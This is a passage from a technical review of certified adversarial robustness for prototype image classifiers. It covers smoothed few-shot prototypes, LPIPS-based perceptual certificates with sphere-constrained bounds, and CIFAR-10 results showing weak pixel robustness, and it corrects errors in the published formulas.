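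The table may also understate the features' value, because the half-gap is a loose bound. An attack on the first-layer classifier needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the average certified radius of 0.86. The pairwise bound or the exact quadratic programs could replace the half-gap on the features, and the composition rule would convert their larger radii into pixel radii. No such figures seem to exist for CIFAR-10, where pixel distances work worst and learned features could help most.

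### Certified prototypes from a few examples

Prototype rules on features are also common in few-shot learning, where a classifier must recognize new classes from one or a few labelled images each. The classifier averages the features of each class's images to get that class's prototype. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) certifies such classifiers with a version of randomized smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages the copies' features instead of counting votes.

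If the network scales every feature vector to length 1, the average over all possible noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√(2/π) / σ, or about 0.8/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds however much the original network stretches distances. With σ = 1, an average feature vector that lies 0.2 from the nearest bisector has a certified pixel radius of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. As with ordinary smoothing, the certificate carries a small chance of error.

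The printed method has two mistakes that can make its radii too large. It divides the difference of the squared distances by 2D² instead of 2D, where D is the distance between the two prototypes. For prototypes 0.5 apart, this doubles the radius. (For prototypes more than 1 apart, it makes the radius too small.)

The method also checks only the second-closest prototype, but the correct radius is the smallest bisector distance over all rival classes. Suppose the features are at 0 on a line and the prototypes of three classes are at 0.5, 0.55 and −0.6. The bisector between the first two prototypes is 0.525 away, but the one between the first and third is only 0.05 away.

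Pautov and colleagues plot certified accuracy for bird species and for subsets of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but don't tabulate it. If their program follows the printed algorithm, those curves need to be recalculated. Certified few-shot prototype classifiers therefore exist in principle, but have no reliable published figures.

### Measuring the adversary's change in features

Voráček and Hein avoided the need for a Lipschitz constant by changing the threat model. They measured the adversary's change with LPIPS, an image distance computed from the features of a fixed network, and used the same distance to find the closest prototype, so every certificate for Euclidean distance applies directly.

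A layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and divides it by the square root of the number of positions in its layer, so that a large grid counts no more than a small one. All the lists are then joined into one long vector φ(x), and the LPIPS distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. The original version also weights the channels to match human judgements, but Voráček and Hein used the unweighted version, with features from AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

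They took this version from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, in which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to defend networks against every change too small for people to notice. In an online study, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements of how visible each of seven types of adversarial change was. On 100 ImageNet classes, a network trained against LPIPS attacks kept 32.5% accuracy when an adversary could choose among five other types of attack. Networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks kept 12.3% and 0.5%.

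### Staying on the sphere

The shortest move to a bisector may end at a point that no image can produce, just as a move in pixel space could end outside the box of valid pixel values. After the scaling, the feature vector at each position has a fixed norm, so it lies on a sphere. AlexNet's features are also never negative. Restricting the adversary to points that meet both constraints enlarges the certified radius.

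Suppose there is a single position with two channels, so that every image maps to a point on a quarter of the unit circle. The input is at (0.6, 0.8), exactly on a right-class prototype, and the wrong-class prototype is at (1.32, 0.8). (Voráček and Hein's prototypes need not lie on the sphere.) The bisector is the vertical line at 0.96, which is 0.36 from the input. The point straight across, (0.96, 0.8), isn't on the circle. The nearest point on the circle that reaches the bisector is (0.96, 0.28), 0.632 away, so restricting points to the circle raises the radius by about three-quarters.

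With many positions, finding this point is a non-convex problem, but a lower bound on its distance requires a search over only one number. Let z be the input's feature vector, v = w_j − w_i, and b = (‖w_i‖² − ‖w_j‖²)/2. A point x is at least as close to the wrong-class prototype w_j as to the right-class prototype w_i when

x·v + b ≥ 0.

If the distance uses K layers, every valid vector has squared length K, so

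‖x − z‖² = 2K − 2x·z.

A lower bound on the distance therefore follows from an upper bound on x·z. For any λ ≥ 0, adding λ times the constraint can't reduce the value, since the constraint's left side is zero or positive:

x·z ≤ x·(z + λv) + λb.

Now consider one position k, where x has length r_k and no negative entries. Its dot product with any list u is at most r_k‖u⁺‖, where u⁺ is u with its negative entries set to zero. Adding up the positions gives

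‖x − z‖² ≥ 2K − 2 [Σ r_k ‖(z_k + λv_k)⁺‖ + λb].

Every λ gives a valid bound. The expression in brackets is convex in λ, so bisection quickly finds its minimum, which gives the best bound. In the example, v = (0.72, 0) and b = −0.6912. With λ = 1 the bound is 0.54, and with λ ≈ 2.98 it is 0.632, the exact answer.

Voráček and Hein's Proposition 3.1 has z − λv and the opposite sign for λb. Those signs fit the reversed constraint, x·v + b ≤ 0, which a correctly classified input already satisfies, so the printed formula gives a radius of zero. The error comes from the appendix, where the proof adds the constraint with the wrong sign. It makes the formula useless but does not overstate robustness. The published radii are well above zero, so the program presumably uses the correct signs.

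The bound can still be too small, because not every point on these spheres comes from an image. Describing exactly which points do would mean inverting the network, which Voráček and Hein call intractable.

### High perceptual robustness, little pixel robustness

On CIFAR-10, the perceptual PNPC labelled 80.3% of test images correctly, compared with 49.2% for the pixel-distance version. Voráček and Hein certified 40.5% against LPIPS changes, and 70.3% were still labelled correctly under an attack. Laidlaw and colleagues' adversarially trained 50-layer ResNet labelled 71.6% correctly without an attack, but only 9.8% under one. The LPIPS radius for this comparison appears to be 0.5, but Voráček and Hein don't state it with the percentages. If the distance uses all five of AlexNet's convolutional layers, no two images can be more than about 3.2 apart.

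The prototype classifier is provably more robust at this radius, since its lower bound is far above the ResNet's upper bound. But it has a built-in advantage because it classifies by the same distance that limits the adversary, so its class scores can't change faster than that distance. The ResNet had to learn such stability from examples. The 30-point gap between 40.5% and 70.3% could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

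Small pixel changes defeat the same classifier. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images stayed correct under attack.

| ℓ∞ size | Accuracy | ℓ2 size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

For ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25, the PNPC that uses pixel distance is certified on 36.4% of images, while the perceptual version is still correct on 29% after an attack. The perceptual version is therefore less robust at that size, even though it classifies far more unaltered images correctly.

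These results are consistent with the certificate. If both tests used the same images, at least 38% of them have a perceptual certificate but change label after a pixel change of at most 4/255. For each of these images, the altered version must lie outside the certified LPIPS ball. A change of 4/255 per pixel is hard to see, so some nearly identical images are far apart in LPIPS. Agreement with human judgements on a sample of attacks doesn't rule out such exceptions, and an adversary can look for them.

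The scaling step may contribute, because it can make faint features produce large LPIPS distances. If the list at some position is (0.01, 0), a change of 0.01 in the second channel turns it by 45 degrees. After scaling to length 1, this counts as much as the same turn in a list a hundred times as long.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that training against LPIPS attacks also protected networks against other kinds of change, so Voráček and Hein leave open whether robustness to LPIPS carries over in general. Adversarial training adjusts the network's own weights, whereas the prototype classifier keeps AlexNet's features, which remain as sensitive to pixel changes as before. The classifier's certificate is useful against an adversary whose changes are small in LPIPS. To cover small pixel changes as well, one would need a limit on how far they can move the features, as the composition rule requires.
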